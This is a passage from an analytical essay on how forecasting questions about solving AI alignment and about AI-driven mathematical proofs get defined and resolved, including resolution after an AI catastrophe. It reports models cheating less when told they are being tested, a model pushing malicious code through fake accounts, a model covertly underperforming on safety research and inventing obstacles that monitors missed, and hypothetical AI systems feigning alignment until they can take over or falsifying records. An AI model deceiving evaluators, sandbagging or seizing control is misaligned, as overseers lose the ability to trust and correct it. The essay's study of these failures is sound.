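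By this definition, the outcome at 7% in Yudkowsky's market, where humanity holds off AGI, is a success, but alignment isn't solved. The definition also doesn't require anyone to use the benefits well. If superintelligent AI could cure cancer and its owners choose not to ask it to, alignment still counts as solved.

Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment doesn't require AI systems to share human values completely, or methods to work for the most powerful AI possible. It doesn't even require safety for the next few decades. One company could solve the problem while another company's AI system has already escaped human control and is about to take over. He defines it this way to separate the technical problem from the politics of who builds what. That is reasonable, but a forecasting question that used his definition could resolve yes shortly before a takeover.

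Carlsmith's condition about drawing on the agents' abilities would be the hardest for a resolver to check. By this he means getting the performance the AI would give if it were trying its best to do the task in the desired way. To confirm this, a resolver would have to know how well the AI could perform, and an AI that was holding back would not reveal that.

### Passing tests

Test results are much easier to look up. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts respecting the limits people have set as part of alignment. A question writer could measure this by requiring, for example, that the leading model in 2030 cheat in fewer than 10% of runs on a named benchmark, and the resolver would need only the published score.

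A score describes behaviour during a test, which is a problem because models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. In one pre-deployment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering the possibility doesn't mean acting on it, and a model that behaved identically either way would not undermine the criterion.

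At least one recent model behaves differently when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, as it took a couple of days and made this comparison in only one environment. Still, Fable 5.2 would have met a 10% limit with the announcement and far exceeded it without. Fable 5.2 also cheated on another task, whose grading had real flaws rather than planted ones.

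*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic scored 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts high for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score means that the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This is a stricter measure than whether the model considered that it might be in a test, which may partly explain why the figure is so far below 96%. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

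Experts can therefore disagree about whether better behavior reflects better alignment. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real person's software during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, using fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer. Newer models behaved better in later investigations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

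A failed test is stronger evidence that a model is misaligned than a passed test is that it is aligned. In replications of the incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Tests can therefore support a "no" on whether alignment is solved, but a "yes" also requires some reason to think the model would behave the same way outside the test.

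A question writer could try to build that reason into the criteria. Evaluation invariance, cheema's term, is the extent to which a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. The criteria could require almost no difference in cheating between these two conditions, as well as a low rate in both. Fable 5.2's 27-point difference would then count against it. Testers can easily tell a model that it is being tested, but if it already suspects a test in nearly every run, they will have few runs in which it believes the situation is real, which makes the difference hard to measure.

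In the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that "Alignment is not solved" and find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. A question could resolve on a future statement from the institute. That would be easy to judge, but the question would again be about expert opinion rather than tests, and the opinion would come from a single body.

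### Counting research

Metaculus has also run questions on the number of AI safety papers, and these questions don't use the word "solved". The count was 560 for the year ending in January 2022. A resolver can search an archive of papers for a list of keywords. Forecasters get their scores within a few years, when there will presumably still be people to award them.

The counts have problems even as a measure of research. The Metaculus essay reports that forecasters expected the yearly number to at least double on average over 2021 to 2026. Yet their median for a ten-year period was less than twice their median for the five-year one, which implies fewer papers in the later years than in the earlier ones. The essay calls a real slowdown implausible and suggests the keywords may be at fault. Terms change, so a keyword list from 2021 may miss safety papers written in 2031. For example, a search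 for "AI safety" might miss a paper on monitorability if its abstract doesn't use the older phrase. McCluskey could tell his judges to read a prompt as people would have in March 2025, but a keyword search can't adjust for changes in language.

Some researchers also don't publish, and the essay notes that concern about the risks of disclosure could make this more common. The count might then fall while the work was going well, and updating the keywords would not fix that.

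Even a perfect count of papers would be ambiguous evidence about whether alignment is close to being solved. Researchers might publish more because they are close to a solution, or because AI systems keep misbehaving in new ways. After a real solution, they might move to other subjects, and the count would drop. AI systems that write papers could also raise the count enormously without anyone learning much. These questions can help funders see how the field is growing, but they shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of whether alignment will be solved.

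### A system that behaves well until it can take over

The hardest case for all these criteria is an AI system that behaves well only because it isn't yet strong enough to take over. Such a system might arrive in 2033, work honestly and usefully for seven years, and take control in 2040, once it runs enough of the economy and the armed forces.

McCluskey's market would resolve in 2034. By then the system's record would be excellent, developers might well have agreed on a plan that relied on it, and p(doom) forecasts would probably have fallen. The market could resolve yes six years early, and this system might be one of the three judges. Shah's check on understanding wouldn't help much, since an expert can fully understand the danger and still not detect it in this system.

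Yudkowsky's market runs until 2200, so it could still be open when the takeover happens. If the system then killed everyone, the outcome would not be okay, but nobody would be left to record that. If the system's goals happened to include a universe full of cheerful life and it treated existing humans well, the outcome could count as okay despite the takeover.

Under Carlsmith's definition, safety can come from a combination of an AI system's options and its motivations. A superintelligent system that would rebel if it could, but can't, might therefore meet the definition for as long as it safely helps people, including with designing its successors. People could then solve alignment in 2034 and fail at it in 2040. Carlsmith accepts that this sounds strange, but his definition doesn't require a solution to be permanent.

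A system that waits to misbehave until it can take over would pass ordinary tests every year. It would also pass a test of evaluation invariance, because until then it has no reason to misbehave in real use either. To catch it, testers would have to convince it that it had a real chance to take over when it didn't. This is much harder than disguising an ordinary test, and the system would have strong reason to suspect a trick.

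A resolver would learn nothing about this system from the number of safety papers. The number might fall in the years before 2040, as researchers who believed the problem was solved moved on to other work.

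## Questions about research that AI may do itself

A question about when researchers will solve a problem usually assumes that the researchers are people. The AI Risk Microdynamics Survey asked about a test that could reveal whether an AI system is misaligned. One respondent thought people could easily fail to develop such a test before AGI, because it would have to extrapolate to the real world further than any existing benchmark and would probably need far better tools for inspecting the inside of an AI system. But the respondent expected the test within a few days of someone deploying an aligned superintelligence, and therefore wanted the question to say "conditional on AGI not being developed".

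### How a deadline turns into a forecast of AI progress

Without those words, a forecaster has to combine two very different futures. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives well before the deadline. Let s be the chance that it then solves the problem and people get to see the solution, and let h be the chance that people solve the problem if AGI doesn't arrive. The probability of a solution by the deadline is

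a · s + (1 − a) · h

Suppose a forecaster puts a at 50%, s at 80% and h at 10%. The answer is 45%, and 40 of those 45 percentage points come from AGI. Doubling h to 20%, out of greater optimism about human researchers, raises the answer only to 50%, while raising a, the chance of AGI, to 70% instead raises it to 59%.

A funder can't easily tell from the published forecast how human research is going. Suppose the forecast is 45% and the chance of success if AGI arrives (s) is 80%. Then the chance of success without AGI (h) is 10% if the chance of AGI is 50%, but 16% if the chance of AGI is 45% and 2% if it is 55%.

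The value of s depends partly on takeover. A misaligned superintelligence might know how to build a test for misalignment and have strong reasons not to share it. So a forecaster who expects misaligned AGI next year could give the same low probability as one who thinks AGI is fifty years away.

The respondent's condition leaves only h, but a question that includes the condition has to be annulled if anyone builds AGI. The futures without AGI may also be unusual. If nobody has built AGI by 2045, the reason might be a war that destroyed the chip factories or a treaty that banned large training runs. Safety research could go much better or much worse in those futures than it is now.

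A more serious problem is that AI can do the research without being AGI. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, says in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who pointed out that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

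In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that AGI had not arrived, because a human mathematician had to guide the whole process. If he is right, a question about the Riemann hypothesis "conditional on AGI not being developed" would have stayed open and resolved yes, even though an AI system did much of the work. Anyone who wants a forecast of human research therefore has to specify how much help from AI is allowed, and can't rely on the AGI condition to set that limit.

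### How much of the work AI has to do

Most forecasting questions about AI and mathematics concern the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Question writers have used several criteria to distinguish AI work from human work.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires in its title that the AI operate independently. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lets people design, train, fine-tune and prompt the model, but not add new mathematical insight. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires that the AI be credited as the principal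 solver, not merely as a tool.

In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* ruled out any human assistance in solving the problem. By February 2026, the market had longer criteria that permitted prompting, so people who traded before and after the change were answering different questions. A trader on Manifold asked why AI alone would solve a problem before AI and humans working together did.

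The Riemann proof suggests the trader had a point. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right analogue of it. He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that one of its suggestions should astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge's insight would disqualify the proof in the market that forbids human insight, but Claude was clearly more than a tool. A resolver could defend naming either of them as the principal solver. Marcus describes a deeply collaborative process driven by a brilliant mathematician, while *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) calls the proof "AI-written".

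Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* handles this better because it offers "Human-AI Collaboration" as a separate answer. In February 2026 that answer stood at 20%, an AI working mostly independently at 3%, people alone at 1.7%, and "No proof" at 75%. But the criteria annul the market if there is no proof, so people who buy "No proof" get a refund if they are right and lose their money if they are wrong. Its price should therefore be zero. Leaving it out and scaling up the other answers gives 81% for a collaboration.

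The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions, is harder to classify. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI showed in September 2026 that solutions can "blow up". About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. That seems autonomous enough for the 2030 market. However, the proof adds an outside force to the fluid, and a mathematician who had quietly been pursuing that unusual approach with Alpöge doubted that a model given only the problem statement would arrive at it within days.

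If a prompt pointed the agents towards that route, it might count as a new mathematical insight from a person. A resolver would need the full prompts and logs to find out, and those belong to OpenAI. A criterion that forbids human insight should require the developer to publish them, and specify what happens if the developer refuses.

A contribution statement that says who did what is much more useful to a resolver than a byline. In August 2026, a paper on the Riemann zeta function appeared with Claude as its author. Its contribution statement attributes the argument and its verification to Claude, but credits a person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. That October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics articles with the company as sole author, a byline that leaves out whatever its mathematicians did. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls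 this choice of author highly unusual.

A trader raised another loophole on Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*. The AI could browse the internet, so if a person proved the hypothesis first, the AI could copy the proof. The question would then only be about whether anyone had proved the hypothesis.

### Proofs and refutations

Many open problems are about whether a statement is true, and it may turn out to be false. The Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* applies only "if it is proved by 2100", so if "proved" is read literally, the answer has to be yes. Forecasters gave it 92% in December 2024, so they presumably took "proved" to mean proved or disproved.

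In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. Several mathematicians then verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A question asking whether AI would prove the conjecture would resolve no, even though the disproof is one of AI's best-known results in mathematics.

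The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a similar case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c greater than 1, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least c^n steps in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on 26 October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, which a computer has checked line by line, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. "Will anyone prove the Exponential Time Hypothesis by 2030?" can now only resolve no, while "Will anyone settle it?" should resolve yes.

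The exact statement of a mathematical problem matters too. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in more general spaces, so if a question writer had left out the words "Hilbert space", a resolver could have said that people answered the question decades ago.

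Forecasting questions about the Millennium Prizes differ on whether a refutation counts. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow a resolution in either direction for Navier–Stokes and for P versus NP. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a market on a crypto wallet's site, requires a positive proof and excludes counterexamples. A fluid that blows up could be read as a counterexample to smoothness or as a positive proof that smoothness can fail. The official problem description lets a solver prove either kind of statement, so the resolver would have to choose between these readings. Metaculus' question about an independent AI avoids this problem by naming proof, disproof and undecidability.

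### Papers, machine checks and prizes

Resolution criteria have to specify what evidence is enough, even when everyone agrees which answer is right. Traditionally, that evidence was a journal article. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only Lean code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. It is hard to see how a journal would referee a proof that long. The Manifold market on human or AI proofs requires publication in a prestigious journal, so it could be annulled even though the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Traders who correctly expected a collaboration would then gain nothing.

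Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so no mathematician has to follow the argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's 17-million-line Lean proof one day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

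That took only a day partly because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows why checking the statement matters. He gives a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem.

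A question writer can avoid this by putting the formal statement into the criteria before anyone has a proof. That is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, but a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and someone would have to check that those lines define the right objects.

Proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a spike in bug discoveries in 2026 as AI models got better at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, although Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being asked. He built a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code. It would be sensible to require that several independent checkers accept a proof, including one of this kind.

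A machine check and a paper can also cover different arguments. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof settles the problem, but a market that requires a peer-reviewed paper would depend on the written proof, which might still contain a mistake.

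Prizes are slower than either. Before awarding one, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires that at least two years pass after publication and that mathematicians generally accept the solution. The Poincaré conjecture is the only Millennium problem with an award so far. Its prize came more than seven years after the first preprint, as *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* notes on the Japanese site 科学なるほど新聞. In late November 2026, the institute's list still marked the Riemann hypothesis "Unsolved".

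In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute defends a deliberately unhurried evaluation of the proof and looks forward to a "rigorous human understanding" of it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were, and the Riemann proof came last. A market that waits for the prize therefore forecasts both how soon AI will find a solution and how fast people will understand it.

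The Solflare traders may have overlooked the delay. In June 2026 they gave a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Under the two-year rule, that would have required a solution published before the end of 2025, and mathematicians had not accepted any. OpenAI has said it won't seek the prize for Navier–Stokes, but the institute could still award it. The institute offered Grigori Perelman the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and he turned it down, so criteria should specify whether the winner has to accept.

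A long delay also makes it more likely that a takeover will happen before the question resolves. If AI systems took control in 2029, a market tied to the prize might never resolve yes, even if AI had solved the problem in 2026.

Only one market on AI and the Millennium problems is known to have resolved, and it didn't test any of this. It had a deadline of June 2025 and required "at least 2 reputable papers" to credit an AI system, without making clear whether that meant journal articles or newspapers. Its list of open problems left out P versus NP and included "the Diophantine Equation". Bad wording rarely causes trouble when the answer is obviously no, and it caused none here because nobody had solved any of the problems. Manifold shows that the market resolved no on 1 July. A similar Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize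 Problems*, stood at 1% in November 2024.

### Results that nobody has released

A resolver can use only public information, and AI companies often have unpublished results. Alpöge finished the Riemann proof late on a Sunday and released it the following Friday, after discussing the timing with Anthropic's leadership. During those five days, anyone forecasting the date of a proof was in effect predicting when it would be released.

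A question on which company's AI first refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis needs to specify whether discovery or release counts, because the answer could differ. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's refutation on 16 October, with no human input. OpenAI released its refutation ten days later.

Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* goes by when a proof is released. It resolves yes if OpenAI's researchers claim a proof in any public document, provided that nobody has released a valid one earlier. If the claim is still in doubt in January 2027, Manifold may postpone the resolution. By April 2026, a trader had put the chance of this happening that year below one in 100,000. The market should resolve no because Alpöge works for Anthropic, but the trader clearly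 did not expect a rival's AI to help prove the hypothesis within months.

The release date is easier to verify than the discovery date, since only the company knows when its model found something. But a criterion based on release misses any solution that someone keeps secret. This seldom matters much for mathematics, but it could matter a great deal for the misalignment test in the survey, because a company might keep the test secret and a misaligned AI system certainly would.

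### Why alignment work is harder to check

A mathematician can state the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and accept any proof that Lean verifies, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Nobody has a formal statement of alignment, so a proof checker can't resolve a question about whether AI will solve it. The previous section's attempts to define a solution relied instead on opinions, outcomes or tests.

AI does well on research tasks whose results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers. They reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For a forecasting question about whether AI can lower the rate of a named failure more than human researchers can, this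 study is strong evidence for yes. It is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure, or about models powerful enough to conceal their failures.

Where no score exists, someone has to judge which work is good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. A model that guessed would average 50%, and with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% about one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), and two newer models scored near chance while one scored below it. AI was settling famous mathematical problems in the same period, so models can evidently be good at mathematics without having this kind of judgement.

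The human figure is also low. If three people each agreed with the labels 77% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would match the labels about 87% of the time. Three models at 60% would reach only about 65% under the same assumption, and models with similar training probably make similar mistakes. The AI judges in Peter McCluskey's market have an easier job because they don't have to rate the research themselves. A question that asked AI judges whether an alignment method works would require them to do that.

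An AI doing research might also do worse work than it could. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff saw the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

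In mathematics, a model that deliberately underperformed could fail to produce a proof, but a sound proof checker would reject an invalid one. In alignment research, it could submit a weak method that looked like the best available, or fail in a way that made the problem look harder than it is. If "Will AI develop a reliable misalignment test by 2030?" resolved no, observers wouldn't know whether AI systems had been unable or unwilling to develop one. OpenAI's comparison suggests that running the same task under both framings and reporting the difference would partly solve this, but only if the model doesn't recognize the comparison.

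### Measuring AI's share of research

Forecasters can be asked how much research AI is doing instead of whether it solved a particular problem. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A resolver could easily apply a threshold to this number. But the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the systems being measured influence the result, and work that Claude "led" may still have involved a lot of human direction. Alpöge's months of work on the Riemann hypothesis would be difficult to rate on such a scale.

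The share of research that AI does is also different from how much AI speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The actual speed-up could be higher, because AI can also help with work that people lead, or lower, because AI-led projects still take time.

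With access to internal data, METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Because METR is independent, its assessment is a better basis for a forecasting question than a company's rating of itself. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

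A resolver would have trouble reproducing METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could accelerate other developers. The estimate also covers progress on well-specified tasks, so a forecaster can't use it to judge whether alignment research has doubled its pace. If alignment research speeds up less than capabilities research, a high estimate would be a reason to lower the probability that people solve alignment in time.

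Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

"Will Anthropic meet its acceleration threshold in 2026?" should therefore resolve yes. But a forecaster who correctly predicted that the company wouldn't observe enough acceleration in its current models that year would lose. A question about measured acceleration should use an outside estimate such as METR's, fix the baseline period and the kinds of tasks in advance, and specify how it resolves if the company withholds the evidence.

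## Who decides the answer after a catastrophe

After a catastrophe, there may be nobody to resolve the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in a comment on a Manifold market about whether, before 2030, AI would kill more than 5% of humans within three months. He described the narrower case of "AI killing half a billion people without disrupting Manifold settlement" and thought it unlikely. The market stood at 5% in March 2025.

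The market can resolve yes only if the deaths happen and someone can still settle it. Suppose a forecaster gives the deaths a 10% chance, and thinks Manifold would have a one in five chance of still working afterwards. The chance of a yes resolution is then

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

or 2%, and in most of the futures where AI kills that many people, the market never resolves.

The chance that anyone settles the question depends on who and what survives the catastrophe. The resolver might die while the platform keeps running, or the institutions that publish the facts might be destroyed. People might survive under AI systems that control the records, or nobody might be left.

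### The resolver is dead but the platform survives

Platforms already have rules for missing resolvers, because people often lose interest in a website. Metaculus may choose a suitable replacement if a member of a Resolution Council is unavailable, and its other questions don't depend on one person.

Manifold relies more on individual creators. Its guidelines for moderators treat creators as inactive after two weeks without a bet, comment or new market. A moderator can then resolve the market if the outcome is obvious. If the criteria are ambiguous, moderators first try to reach the creator, and may wait a couple of months. If they can't reach the creator, three moderators can settle the market, but only if all three agree that one interpretation is clearly better supported. Otherwise it resolves N/A.

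These rules should work well for a market on a football match, but markets on AI catastrophe depend more on the creator's judgement. Scrooge McDuck, for instance, had not decided whether his markets would count a pandemic that people had used AI to design. If he died in that pandemic, three moderators would have to infer his decision from his comments. Even if each of them independently had an 80% chance of concluding "yes", they would all agree only 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Otherwise, the market would resolve N/A. A majority vote would always give an answer, though sometimes the wrong one.

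Creators can also appoint several resolvers in advance. For example, Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* resolves according to the votes of three judges. The creator has a $1,000 bet on the outcome and trades in the market, so the judges mainly serve to prevent bias. But having three also makes it less likely that one death leaves the market without a resolver.

### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

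Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* introduced the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a standing panel that any forecasting project could use. It would start with at least five AI researchers from different organisations, who would decide by majority vote on a date fixed in advance and would not have to justify their verdicts. The organisers had four types of question in mind.

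Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose someone in 2000 predicted that by 2020 an AI system would become superhuman at the board game Othello only by playing against itself. The technology of 2020 very plausibly made this possible, but nobody had bothered to build the system, so the prediction was strictly wrong. The council could instead judge whether someone with that technology and a given budget would have succeeded.

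Similarity questions are about whether two measurements are comparable. If researchers abandon one benchmark for another, the council could judge whether a score on the new one is as good as a given score on the old one. Definition questions are about what terms mean, for example how much "hard-coded domain knowledge" a system may have and still count as having learned a game by itself. For valuation questions, such as how plausible an alignment research agenda will seem to an evaluator in three years, the council's opinion is the answer.

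All four types come up in questions that an AI takeover could disrupt. If AI systems cure disease X without seeking approval, a council could judge whether a regulator would have approved the treatment. If Freedom House has closed, the council could judge whether another organisation's index is similar enough. Whether AI was the "principal" cause of a billion deaths is a matter of definition, and whether alignment is solved is largely a matter of valuation.

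The council doesn't seem to have become an established institution. The later post *Long list of AI questions* worded many questions in terms of "a resolution council", but described them as easier to resolve if one could find a council willing to make the effort. The council's request form, Parallel Forecast's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, was still online in November 2025, but any verdicts the council reached are hard to find.

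Even an active council would be less likely to survive a catastrophe than its size suggests. If half of all people died, and each of five members had an independent 50% chance of dying, the chance of losing all five would be about 3%. But AI researchers tend to live in a few cities, so their deaths wouldn't be independent. Question writers can make a council more likely to survive by choosing members who live on several continents and specifying who replaces them.

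### Institutions have collapsed

A resolver that survives the catastrophe still needs a source for the answer. If a source is defunct, obsolete or inadequate, Metaculus administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent. Question writers can override this by specifying that the question resolves Ambiguous if the source disappears, or that it concerns only what that source publishes.

After a collapse, every equivalent source might be gone too. If national statistical offices had stopped working, nobody could easily tell whether the world's population had fallen by 8% or 12%, which would decide a question with a 10% threshold. A 95% fall would be much easier to recognise, even from survivors' rough estimates.

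Much smaller failures already cause problems with resolution. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, a post on an investment firm's blog, describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which was resolved using the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its website until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets.

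Some question writers have planned for collapse. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves either N/A or by the Manifold team's judgment if civilizational collapse makes it unresolvable. This assumes the team will still be working after the collapse, and the criteria don't specify when the team should judge the market instead of cancelling it.

Waiting would often be better. Metaculus can also resolve a question again if the first resolution turns out to be wrong. If civilization recovered after thirty years, historians might reconstruct the death toll. But someone would need to have kept the criteria and the forecasts, so platforms that want to be useful after a collapse should store copies in several countries.

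### AI controls the records

The rules for defunct sources work only if people notice that a source has failed. If AI systems published false statistics, Metaculus' administrators could replace the source as inadequate, but they would first have to discover the deception. Manifold's moderators can correct a blatant misresolution, which the guidelines define as one that everyone agrees is wrong. They are not supposed to change a resolution that someone could defend, even poorly. AI systems that controlled the news could probably keep a false resolution defensible.

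People may already have tried this on a small scale. The a16z crypto post describes a contract on territorial control that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the outcome. A careful resolver could check such a map against other reports, but after a takeover, the same AI systems might control both.

Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, uses a system called UMA instead of a single resolver. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how it works. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period of between two hours and two days. If someone does, which happens with only about 1.5% of proposals, holders of UMA's tokens vote, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

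Token holders can disagree with traders about what ordinary words mean. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. It drew more than $200 million in trading. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders considered a suit. The token holders resolved the market to "No", and traders complained that a few voters had too much power. UMA's co-founder rejected claims of manipulation.

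UMA is designed so that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than an attacker could gain from it. This may deter people who want to make money on Polymarket, but it wouldn't deter an AI system that controlled much of the economy and wanted to hide this from the public, because that system wouldn't be seeking trading profits.

Resolvers can partly protect themselves by checking things in person. For disease X, they could visit hospitals in several countries and examine patients, but they couldn't check the size of the world's population or the loyalties of the AI systems in its armies this way.

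### Nobody is left

Metaculus and Manifold don't seem to have a general rule for human extinction, so some question creators have written their own. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong, and it resolves N/A if every human dies within 24 months of that automation. The market on why humanity is still alive in 2035 has a similar clause. Nobody would be left to apply these clauses, but they can still change what a forecast means while everyone is alive, as the next section explains.

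The market on which organization would be responsible if AI wiped out humanity has detailed rules for assigning blame, but they apply only when nobody is left to use them. Its creator, Ihor Kendiukhov, lists it with several others in *AI Doom Markets*. A commenter there pointed out that traders in many such markets can't benefit if their shares resolve yes, which makes the markets "effectively" polls weighted by mana.

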